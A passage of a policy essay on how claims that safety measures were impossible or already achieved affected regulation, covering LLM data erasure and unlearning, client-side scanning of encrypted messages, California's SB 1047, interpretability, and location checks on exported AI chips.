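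The claim about filters was weaker. Blocking a whole name was feasible. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT's replies broke off at a handful of names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom the chatbot had falsely described as a convicted criminal. Blocking a name is crude because it affects everyone who shares it. But a second program could check whether an answer states a particular person's birth date and withhold only that. It would miss some phrasings and need extra computation. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to build it, but they would have concerned cost and reliability rather than feasibility. The company could also have trained the model to say that it did not know private individuals' birth dates.

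Web search offers another partial remedy. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, because ChatGPT had falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children. By then OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and noyb acknowledged that the chatbot had stopped repeating the accusation. The group objected that the false information might remain in the model, but protecting the man's reputation depended mostly on suppressing the accusation in ChatGPT's answers rather than removing it from the model.

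The Norwegian complaint contains an overstatement in the other direction. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to "fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results". Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can make a particular falsehood rare, but no published method can eliminate inaccurate results about a person.

OpenAI described its limits more precisely in another case, after a Dutch resident asked for all the personal data it had used to train its models. The *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, summarises the company's answer of November 2024. OpenAI said its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had found no trace of this person's, but such a search would not find every mention of them. It promised to filter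 the person's verified data out of future training runs.

The experts at the July 2025 roundtable lend this answer some support. They noted that people write the same address in many ways, and that a developer must train a classifier to find everything about one person. They said training a good one isn't necessarily hard, but doing so at scale can be costly and impractical. The obstacles to finding everything about a person are therefore reliability and expense. It is feasible to find an exact email address, since OpenAI has done it.

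### What regulators did with these claims

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was among the first to address the question. After it restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, its notice *ChatGPT* (2023), dated 12 April, set conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to let people have inaccurate data about them corrected, or erased if correction was "technically unfeasible". This feasibility clause is useful because a company that proves the preferred remedy impossible must still provide a different one. On 28 April the Garante allowed the service to return, and recorded OpenAI's statement that correction was technically impossible for the time being. The clause came before that statement, so the record doesn't establish that OpenAI's claim was the reason for it, but the regulator did accept the claim without publishing a test. The clause didn't settle the matter, because a year later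 OpenAI told Schrems that it couldn't selectively erase his date of birth either.

The European Data Protection Board's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (May 2024) states that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", a line that The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* also highlighted. The report denies such claims legal effect without examining whether they are true. Its views are preliminary and not binding. The principle implies that a company that really can't comply must change or withdraw its product, but the authorities did not order that.

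No regulator has yet ruled on the substance of noyb's complaints. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the Schrems case, records that the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement and then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. The case went to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters, and reached a complaints unit there in January 2025. The Norwegian complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending about 20 months after filing.

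Ireland's Data Protection Commission closed the Dutch case in 2025 by declaring it amicably resolved. The complainant had told OpenAI in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. After OpenAI responded again, the commission asked the complainant to object if they were still unhappy, and received no reply. The commission did not say that it had inspected the training data or checked the search for the email address. The outcome shows that a company's description of its own limits can end a case, but it isn't evidence that the description was correct.

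Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, imposed in November 2024, did not produce a ruling on correcting or erasing data. The breaches listed in ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* concern matters such as the legal basis for training, privacy notices and age checks, and do not include a failure to correct or erase data. A Rome court annulled the fine on a procedural point on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

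The claim that unlearning works has had less effect on law than its prominence in policy papers suggests. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 mentions unlearning as something a developer might assess after a person reports that a model has reproduced their data, but creates no duty to use it. An interim scientific report for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 said that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", but the later experiments on recovery make this doubtful for open models. The FTC's deletion orders did not rely on unlearning. Its use by American enforcers remains a proposal. Hutson and colleagues suggest it as a partial remedy, in proportion to the harm, with rigorous methods for legally significant requests and filters for everyday use.

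The difficulty of removal may have more influence. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to let AI developers process some sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in their training sets despite efforts to avoid it. This proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. Under its draft Article 9(5), reproduced by the European dentists' association CED (2026), developers would have to remove such data from datasets and models once they identify it. If removal needs "disproportionate effort", they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, quotes the Commission as explaining that this exception applies notably where removing memorised data "would require re-engineering" the system or model.

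Here an official text justifies a rule by claiming that something is infeasible. This is the strongest grade of influence, although the rule is only a proposal and the text doesn't attribute the claim to any company. The text also adopts Cooper's distinction in substance, allowing suppression when removal would be too burdensome. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that sensitive data could then stay in AI systems. The research supports part of that objection, since nearly every removal from a large language model requires retraining, so suppression could easily become the usual practice. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report, recommends that developers be obliged to avoid, remove and protect such data, in that order, throughout a system's life. On that reading, a developer that couldn't remove the data from one model would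 have to exclude it from the next.

The draft paragraph sets no test for what is "disproportionate" or for whether a filter protects the data "effectively". According to noyb, which opposes the GDPR amendments, they were still before the Council of the EU as of 21 September 2026.

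## Can encrypted messages be scanned for abuse material without weakening them?

End-to-end encryption makes a message readable only on the devices of the people in the conversation, so the company that carries it can't check it for child sexual abuse material. Proposals to check encrypted messages would therefore scan them on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning. Engineers can build it, and it can match known images with few accidental errors. It is much less reliable at recognising new images or grooming (an adult's manipulation of a child for sexual purposes). Whether scanning weakens encryption depends largely on who learns the result. The UK has passed a law that could require such scanning, though it had not established that a suitable tool exists. EU negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of their own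 law.

### What encryption rules out

On services such as Signal and WhatsApp, the sender's device encrypts each message with a key that it shares only with the recipient's device, so the company's servers can't read the messages they pass on. Someone who has only the encrypted message can learn little about the original except its approximate length. Eerke Boiten, a professor at De Montfort University, writes in *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, that such a person can't tell whether the original's last bit is a zero, let alone whether it contains abuse material.

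A company can't detect an abuse image from an encrypted message alone. If it could, it would have learned something about the contents, which is what the encryption is meant to prevent. Better engineering can't remove that contradiction. Nor can homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, because the result is also encrypted and only the holder of the key can read it.

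A user's device can check an encrypted message because it has to handle the readable version. If a phone blurs a nude picture and warns the child who received it, without alerting anyone else, the message stays private. But if the phone reports the picture to a company or the police, an outsider learns something about the message, even though nobody has broken the encryption.

The social media company X told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that scanning for specific content "cannot be achieved without compromising end-to-end encryption", according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026; CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse). X is right about scanning that reports to an outsider if encryption means that only the participants learn anything about a message, but wrong if encryption only has to protect messages in transit.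 People who agree on every technical fact can therefore still disagree about whether scanning "breaks" encryption, because they define encryption differently.

### Apple's design for scanning on the phone

The most detailed plan for client-side scanning by a large company came from Apple in August 2021. It covered photographs that users were uploading to Apple's iCloud storage, not messages, but a messaging service could use a similar design. It had five steps:

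1. The phone computes a perceptual hash of each photograph, a fingerprint code that survives resizing or compression.
2. The phone compares the code with a scrambled list of codes for known abuse images, supplied by child-protection organisations in at least two countries.
3. The phone attaches the encrypted result to the upload. Neither the phone nor its owner learns whether there was a match.
4. Apple can decrypt the results only after an account reaches about 30 matches.
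5. An Apple employee checks the matches and, if they are correct, reports the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within weeks, outsiders extracted the hashing software from iPhones and produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such pairs. Its estimate covered only accidental matches. Neither the second check nor the minimum number of matches needed to flag an account addressed the objection that a government might order Apple to search for other pictures. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

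### Known images, new images and grooming

Finding known abuse images only requires comparing each image with a list. Ordinary pictures rarely match by accident, but people can alter their images to avoid a match. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2022), Shubham Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London made small changes that let more than 99.9% of test images escape matching while looking much the same. Loosening the match enough to hinder the attack would probably have wrongly flagged over a billion images a day. Matching is therefore reliable when people take no precautions, but it has not been shown to be robust against deliberate evasion.

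To recognise a new abuse image, a trained classifier must determine both whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. The same nude picture can be abuse, a family snapshot or a medical record. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had closed a father's account over photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. Grooming is even harder to detect, because the evidence may lie in how a conversation develops over weeks, and the software has to handle slang, jokes and many languages.

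In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order services, including encrypted ones, to look for all three. Its impact assessment supported the proposal with accuracy figures from people who had developed the tools:

| Task | Figure in the impact assessment | Origin | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images | At most 1 false match in 50 billion | Hany Farid, co-developer of the matching tool PhotoDNA | Deliberately altered images and mistakes in the list |
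| New images | 99.9% of flags correct, with 80% of abuse images found | Thorn, a non-profit that sells the classifier | How rare abuse images are in ordinary messages |
| Grooming | 88% of flags correct | Microsoft, which developed the tool | Grooming that the tool missed |

The Commission cited these figures in the official record, so their influence on the proposal gets the strongest of the three grades. But the figures don't show how well the tools would work on private messages. For example, if half of Thorn's test images were abusive, then on a service where one image in 100,000 is abusive, only about one in every hundred images the classifier flagged would be abusive. Microsoft's figure came from English-language text, and the EU has 24 official languages.

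In 2024 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports through NCMEC and judged nearly half of them irrelevant under German criminal law. That share is only a rough guide to how often scanning software is wrong. Some of the irrelevant reports were software errors, but others concerned material that American rules cover and German law doesn't, or came from users rather than software.

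### The argument over safety

The best-known technical case for scanning is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who were technical directors at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its cyber security arm. They wrote in a personal capacity that they had found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. To stop a government from adding a political image to the list of banned pictures, they suggested having child-protection groups in several countries control the list and letting outsiders verify that every user has the same one. Human moderators would review matches before anyone contacted the police.

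Child-protection organisations add that leaving messages unscanned also harms children. Meta began encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million that year to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC attributed part of the fall to encryption and part to a change that let companies bundle related reports, so the difference isn't a count of missed cases. Still, a company is likely to report less abuse when it can no longer see it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that maintains a list of known abuse images, argues that blocking those images before encryption would protect victims without reading anybody's conversations.

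Fourteen security researchers, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, made the opposing case in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They argued that software that searches every phone and reports to outsiders is bulk surveillance, whatever it searches for. It gives criminals and hostile states a new target on the device, and offenders can study the software and learn to evade it. A government can widen the search by ordering a change to the list of material it looks for, without needing anyone to build a new system.

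Levy and Robinson's safeguards would make secret misuse of the list harder. Cryptography can prove that everyone has the same list and that named organisations approved it. But it can't prove to users that the list contains only abuse images, because users can't lawfully view them. They would have to trust the organisations, and a legislature could later change the rules those organisations follow. How likely that is, and whether protecting children justifies the risk, are political judgements. But the claim that offenders will evade the software can be tested, and Jain's experiment supports it.

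Opponents sometimes present these judgements as technical facts. A respondent to Ofcom cited a report from a seminar held by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, which calls it "technically impossible to reliably" detect abuse in encrypted messages while preserving privacy. The word "reliably" makes this partly a claim about error rates, which could improve. The campaign group Index on Censorship argues in *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) that British scanning orders would in effect end access to encrypted messaging in the UK. That outcome would depend on what the orders required and whether companies withdrew, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Supporters also overstate their case when they infer from a plausible design that a safe system is available.

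### Five prototypes and an evaluation without tests

In September 2021 Priti Patel, then the British home secretary, launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund to develop tools that would keep children safe on encrypted services while respecting privacy. According to Boiten's account, five companies received £85,000 each, and two of them, Cyacomb and DragonflAI, later received another £129,500 each. The awards totalled £684,000. The government also asked REPHRAIN, a publicly funded research centre on online harms, to evaluate the prototypes. REPHRAIN announced its *Evaluation Report* as, to its knowledge, the first independent public evaluation of industry tools for protecting children online.

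The evaluators set out nine groups of criteria, including security, performance, fairness and human rights, and consulted the public on them. They asked how realistic the test data was, how developers measured false positives and what happened when users tried to avoid detection. But the companies had only five months for their projects, and the evaluators worked from descriptions, fortnightly progress reports, a risk register and review sessions, according to Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) Boiten writes that the evaluators had no access to the code and could not test the tools. They therefore couldn't establish error rates or assess effectiveness, robustness or scalability.

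They still found serious gaps:

- No project could claim to detect new abuse images reliably. Cyacomb's tool recognised only images already on the IWF's list. Others looked for adult sexual material, or for nudity together with a face that appeared young, which would wrongly flag some adults and miss pictures without faces.
- The developers had made little provision for false positives, such as a way to appeal or a plan for handling errors at scale.
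- Several tools scanned or reported without the user's knowledge.
- Most developers presented the possibility of using their tool to find other content as a selling point rather than a danger.

Boiten is an open critic of the fund and had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN its £7 million grant, so his praise for the evaluation isn't disinterested. But the gaps he describes are missing safeguards, which the evaluators could identify from documents. Results from early prototypes can't rule out that someone will eventually build a good tool, but they also can't support a claim that good tools already exist, and REPHRAIN's team did not endorse any of the prototypes.

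In August 2023, months after the evaluation, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the BBC that technology was being developed to give access to abuse material while preserving encryption. An accurate summary of the evidence would have added that no independent evaluator had measured how well it worked.

### A feasibility condition that isn't in the Act

Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 (clause 122 of the bill) lets Ofcom issue a Technology Notice to an online service. Signal and WhatsApp had said they would leave the UK rather than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023, Lord Parkinson, the minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, said that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology had met minimum standards of accuracy.

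Lord Moylan, a member of the minister's party, asked where this was in the clause. "The technical feasibility is not built into the clause", he said, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Lord Parkinson replied that if no technology met the accuracy and privacy requirements, Ofcom could not require the use of one.

Lord Moylan was right about the text of the Act. Ofcom states that it will consider technical feasibility before issuing a notice, "although not required to under the Act". The Act does require measures in Ofcom's codes of practice to be technically feasible, and the codes can't recommend automated scanning of private messages. Parliament could have applied the same feasibility requirement to notices but didn't.

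The minister's reply also covered only half of the power. A notice can require a service to use accredited technology, which means a tool must already have passed accreditation. But a notice can instead require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool for detecting child abuse content, including in private messages. Ofcom can issue this second kind of notice when no suitable tool exists, though it must take the state of the technology into account when it sets the deadlines. Under this technology-forcing power, a company could spend years seeking a tool without anyone having established that one is possible.

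The Act has other safeguards. Before issuing any notice, Ofcom must commission a report from an independent expert, warn the company and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. If it wants to require accredited technology, it must also consider free expression, the risk of breaching privacy law and whether a less intrusive measure would achieve a similar result. A company could argue at these stages that a notice is technically infeasible, but Ofcom would decide how much weight to give that argument.

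### Why Ofcom decided against compulsory testing

The Act makes accreditation the main check on accuracy, so the value of accreditation depends on how Ofcom establishes that a tool works. In December 2024 Ofcom's *Technology notices consultation* proposed two options. Under the first, assessors would audit the developer's evidence on technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Under the second, tools that passed the audit would also undergo independent performance tests.

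On 8 May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to adopt the audit alone. It cited the cost to itself and developers, and said expensive and complex tests might deter developers from applying for accreditation, which is voluntary. It also wanted standards "no higher than is necessary", to reduce the risk that no technology would pass, leaving Ofcom unable to require any.

The consultancy PUBLIC estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that a scheme with independent tests would cost between £1.2 million and £9.3 million to set up, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. Annual costs would be £340,000 to £1.1 million with tests and £146,000 to £628,000 without. The testers would also need lawful access to abuse images, which few organisations are allowed to hold, and a secure place to use them. Still, the two highest setup estimates differ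 by £7.5 million, which is only slightly more than REPHRAIN's grant and a modest sum for evidence about software that could search the private messages of millions of people.

The other reasons are weaker. A test is useful even if no tool passes it, and Ofcom itself accepts that if every applicant failed, probably none had sufficiently accurate technology. Lowering the standard to avoid that outcome undermines Lord Parkinson's assurance, which relied on accreditation to keep out tools that don't work.

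Ofcom also declined to make developers use a common dataset, although the National Crime Agency had said that testing tools on the same data could build trust. Ofcom argued that it could not easily tell whether a developer had run such a test honestly or had processed the data to improve the score. But this problem is at least as serious when developers choose their own datasets, and independent testing would largely solve it.

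To be accredited, a tool must pass every objective, and its developers must report its false positive rate. They also need at least 80 points out of 100 on performance metrics, which is a mark for their evidence, not an 80% accuracy rate. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom can also arrange independent tests of whether the tool suits a particular service. Those tests may be the first chance to examine how the tool performs on encrypted messages, because accreditation assesses accuracy "in the abstract".

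Ofcom declined to exclude scanning tools for encrypted services from accreditation. It conceded that "suitable technology may not currently exist", but said it didn't need to reach a view. So nearly five years after the government launched its fund, the regulator with the power to require scanning had not determined whether it was feasible. The government still had to decide on the standards, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed as under deliberation after Ofcom's advice.

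### How encrypted messages left the EU proposal

The European Parliament commissioned a complementary impact assessment of the Commission's proposal, and its research service published it in April 2023. The assessment found that tools for detecting known images were relatively accurate, but tools for detecting new images and grooming were much less accurate. It found no technology that could detect abuse material in end-to-end encrypted messages without a high error rate, and concluded that scanning everyone's messages would conflict with fundamental rights. It relied on research and expert opinion rather than a new trial. It was more useful to legislators than the Commission's figures because it treated the three detection tasks separately and didn't depend on the developers' own numbers.

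In November 2023 the Parliament adopted a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited scanning elsewhere to suspects, with a judge's approval. The position's timing and direction suggest that the assessment had some influence, but members also had legal and political reasons to oppose the proposal, so the assessment gets the middle grade of influence. The Council, which represents the member states, took two more years to agree on its position. Its mandate of 26 November 2025 dropped the explicit obligation to scan private messages, according to a report quoted in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

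A temporary EU law lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages, which EU privacy rules would otherwise restrict. An earlier version lapsed in April 2026. The new one, adopted in July, runs until 3 April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

Negotiators have also provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), on the community news site anoni.net. They still disagree about unencrypted messages. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the choice as between letting companies scan all users voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects. A sixth round of political talks ended in late September without agreement on private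 chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). In late November the Parliament still insisted on targeted scanning approved by a judge, which the Council and the Commission opposed (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

The negotiators must also decide whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming, the two tasks with the weakest evidence of accuracy. They scheduled their next round of talks for 8 December 2026.

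## When have claims that safety was impossible, or already solved, held back regulation?

Investors and regulated companies have told lawmakers that a danger no longer exists, or that nobody can do what a bill requires. Three such campaigns since 2023 had mixed results. California legislators softened an AI safety bill after opponents said its requirements were impossible to meet, but the governor gave other reasons for vetoing it. In Congress, lawmakers amended a bill on tracking exported AI chips to allow a longer deadline and more ways to comply. Industry groups were questioning whether tracking was feasible while Nvidia, the leading chip designer, was building software to do it. The boldest claim, that researchers had solved the problem of seeing inside AI models, has had no visible effect on any law.

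### The claim that the black box was open

A large AI model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from rules that someone wrote. Even its developers can't work out from those numbers why it gave a particular answer, so such a model is often called a black box. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside it.

In 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told a House of Lords committee that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models work internally, had been solved. Advocates of safety guidelines often mention this problem, the firm wrote, but "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which it said ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website critical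 of AI development, points out that the firm didn't specify the advances. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* also warned that "overbearing regulations" could cede Western leadership to China.

The firm made the same claim in an open letter to President Joe Biden in November 2023. The signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated it to the US Senate at a bipartisan forum.

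Interpretability researchers rejected the statement. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said the error was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado later admitted, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much about the issue. *If Anyone Builds It* found no evidence that the firm or the signatories corrected the record with either government.

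The firm's conclusion wouldn't have followed even if its premise had been true, because understanding how an open model works doesn't stop somebody from downloading it and retraining it for a harmful purpose.

By December 2024 the research lab Transluce could partly explain why a small model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Parts of the model associated with dates and Bible verses were active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model gave the right answer. In 2026 researchers can link many internal patterns in large models to recognisable concepts, sometimes change behaviour by altering those patterns, and trace some of the steps behind an answer. They still can't fully explain how a leading model works, or rule out dangerous behaviour by inspecting its internals.

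Any effect on policy is hard to find. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, so a letter sent in November can't have shaped it. The Lords committee reported the following February. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee found the British government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and urged more attention to opportunities. That advice suited Andreessen Horowitz, but the committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. The summary mentions no finding about the black box. The link between the claim and the committee's advice therefore gets the weakest grade of influence, a coincidence in time.

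### What opponents said SB 1047 would require

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm if their AI models cost more than $100 million to train. Its opponents argued that some of the precautions were impossible. *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign co-written by Lovely, describes the main objections and how the bill changed.

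Andreessen Horowitz objected that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous capabilities. But the bill required "reasonable assurance", which under its text did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care".

The other concerned the bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. Andreessen Horowitz argued that this would kill open-source AI, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Wiener replied that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivative models they no longer controlled, and legislators amended it to make this "crystal clear".

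The opponents were wrong that the bill required developers to recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded, or to prove that a general-purpose model has no dangerous use. Neither is possible, so a legislator who checked only the technical half of the claim with an engineer would have come away believing the objection.

Part of the objection still holds after this correction. Even "reasonable assurance" requires some way to measure how dangerous a model is, and Guha and colleagues found no agreed method. Assurance would also have been harder to give for an open model, because outsiders can undo its safeguards with a little further training. The change to "care" eased this problem because a developer can meet a duty of care by taking the precautions a careful company would take, even when the available tests are poor.

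Both amendments came after the objections and moved the bill in the direction opponents wanted, so the claims' influence on the text gets the middle grade. Wiener's explanation is fairly strong evidence that the claims led to the change in the shutdown clause, though he presented it as a clarification rather than a concession.

Governor Gavin Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 relied on neither objection. Newsom argued that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He said smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. His argument resembles Guha and colleagues' doubt about using a model's size as a stand-in for danger. It concerns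 how well a threshold identifies risky models and doesn't depend on whether a developer can shut one down.

The impossibility claims may still have helped create the opposition Newsom faced. Lovely traces how others repeated them. Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi approvingly cited Li and a letter from several members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter against the bill. A legislator who received all of these could have mistaken repetition for independent confirmation. But the record doesn't show that any of these statements changed Newsom's decision. A year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

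### How a delay can reveal where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions, often by shipping chips legally to a company in a third country, such as Malaysia, which relabels them and sends them on. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

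Regulators could check where chips are by measuring how long they take to answer a message. GPS is a poor alternative, because its signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. The delay-based method works as follows:

1. A landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip an unpredictable message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key built into it and returns the result.
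3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records the round-trip time.
4. Software converts that time into a maximum distance. With several servers, the chip must be somewhere inside the overlap of their circles.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, give the conversion as

r = ½ρκc.

Here *r* is the maximum distance, *ρ* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum. The factor *κ* is about two-thirds, because light travels more slowly in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds about 100 km to the maximum distance. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within about 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds.

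A smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is nearby, while a slow reply is inconclusive. A reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a chip in Malaysia on a bad connection. Without servers close to the approved data centres, the system would either wrongly flag honest customers or provide very little information about where chips are.

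### What tests and assessments have found

Alpay and Alpay tried the distance check on rented machines in 2026. When they measured from a machine declared to be in Sofia to known servers, they could narrow its position only to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, which didn't rule out Reykjavik. They then had public probes around the world contact the machines instead. After discarding one probe with an impossible reading, they used 168 probes to place a machine with an Nvidia B200, a recent chip, within 44 km of its declared site. They placed a machine with an older V100, which had fewer probes nearby, within 270 km. Both results ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

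These are good results for telling countries apart, but they cover two machines whose operators weren't trying to hide them. The researchers also replaced the secret key with a fingerprint based on tiny timing differences inside each chip. They showed that this fingerprint could distinguish chips of different models, but relied on earlier work for distinguishing chips of the same model. The same-model test is more important because a smuggler would be more likely to substitute an identical model.

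Determined evasion remains a problem. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that fast private connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is a danger mainly when software estimates position from typical internet delays, since no optical fibre can carry a signal faster than the limit in the formula. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements directly. The method also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they must be installed and connected before they can respond.

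Physical inspections also have weaknesses. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved replacing the missing servers with non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using delay checks to find suspicious cases and inspections to follow them up.

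Cost estimates vary, even when they draw on the same report. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the think tank IAPS, proposed the delay-based method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites it for a total below $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same report for up to $1 million for the chips' software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers. Any of these sums is small for Nvidia, but a legislator could hear a figure more than ten times too low, depending on which paper was quoted.

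*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the closest thing to a disinterested feasibility assessment. It concludes that regulators could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that the checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it says have received too little attention. This assessment is more useful to lawmakers than a yes or no, because it specifies what the checks would achieve without claiming that they would stop smuggling.

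### The Chip Security Act and the industry's objections

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. Bill Foster, a sponsor and former particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's chips already, and independent experts agreed.

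Nvidia responded with a different argument in August 2025. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to hardware that lets somebody disable a chip remotely, because hackers could exploit it and customers would lose trust. The statement doesn't claim that location checks are impossible, and it accepts optional software that runs with the user's knowledge. The worry had some basis, because Foster also wanted chips that would refuse to start without a proper licence. But the Chip Security Act doesn't require this. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a provision that the bill can't be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

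Trade associations raised doubts about feasibility. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility" review before it legislated. In March 2026 the association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

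By then Nvidia had built something very similar. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Nvidia confirmed it had developed optional software that uses the delay in communicating with its own servers to indicate which country a chip is in. Foster later said that when he discussed the bill's requirements with Nvidia's representatives, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is weaker evidence than the software, because he sponsored the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it.

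On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tool for such checks, called Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). This shows that Nvidia can run the system at scale, but not how many smuggled chips it would find, since companies that agree to install it are the least likely to be hiding anything. Nvidia's servers also make the measurements, whereas CSET recommends that a certified third party run them to avoid a conflict of interest.

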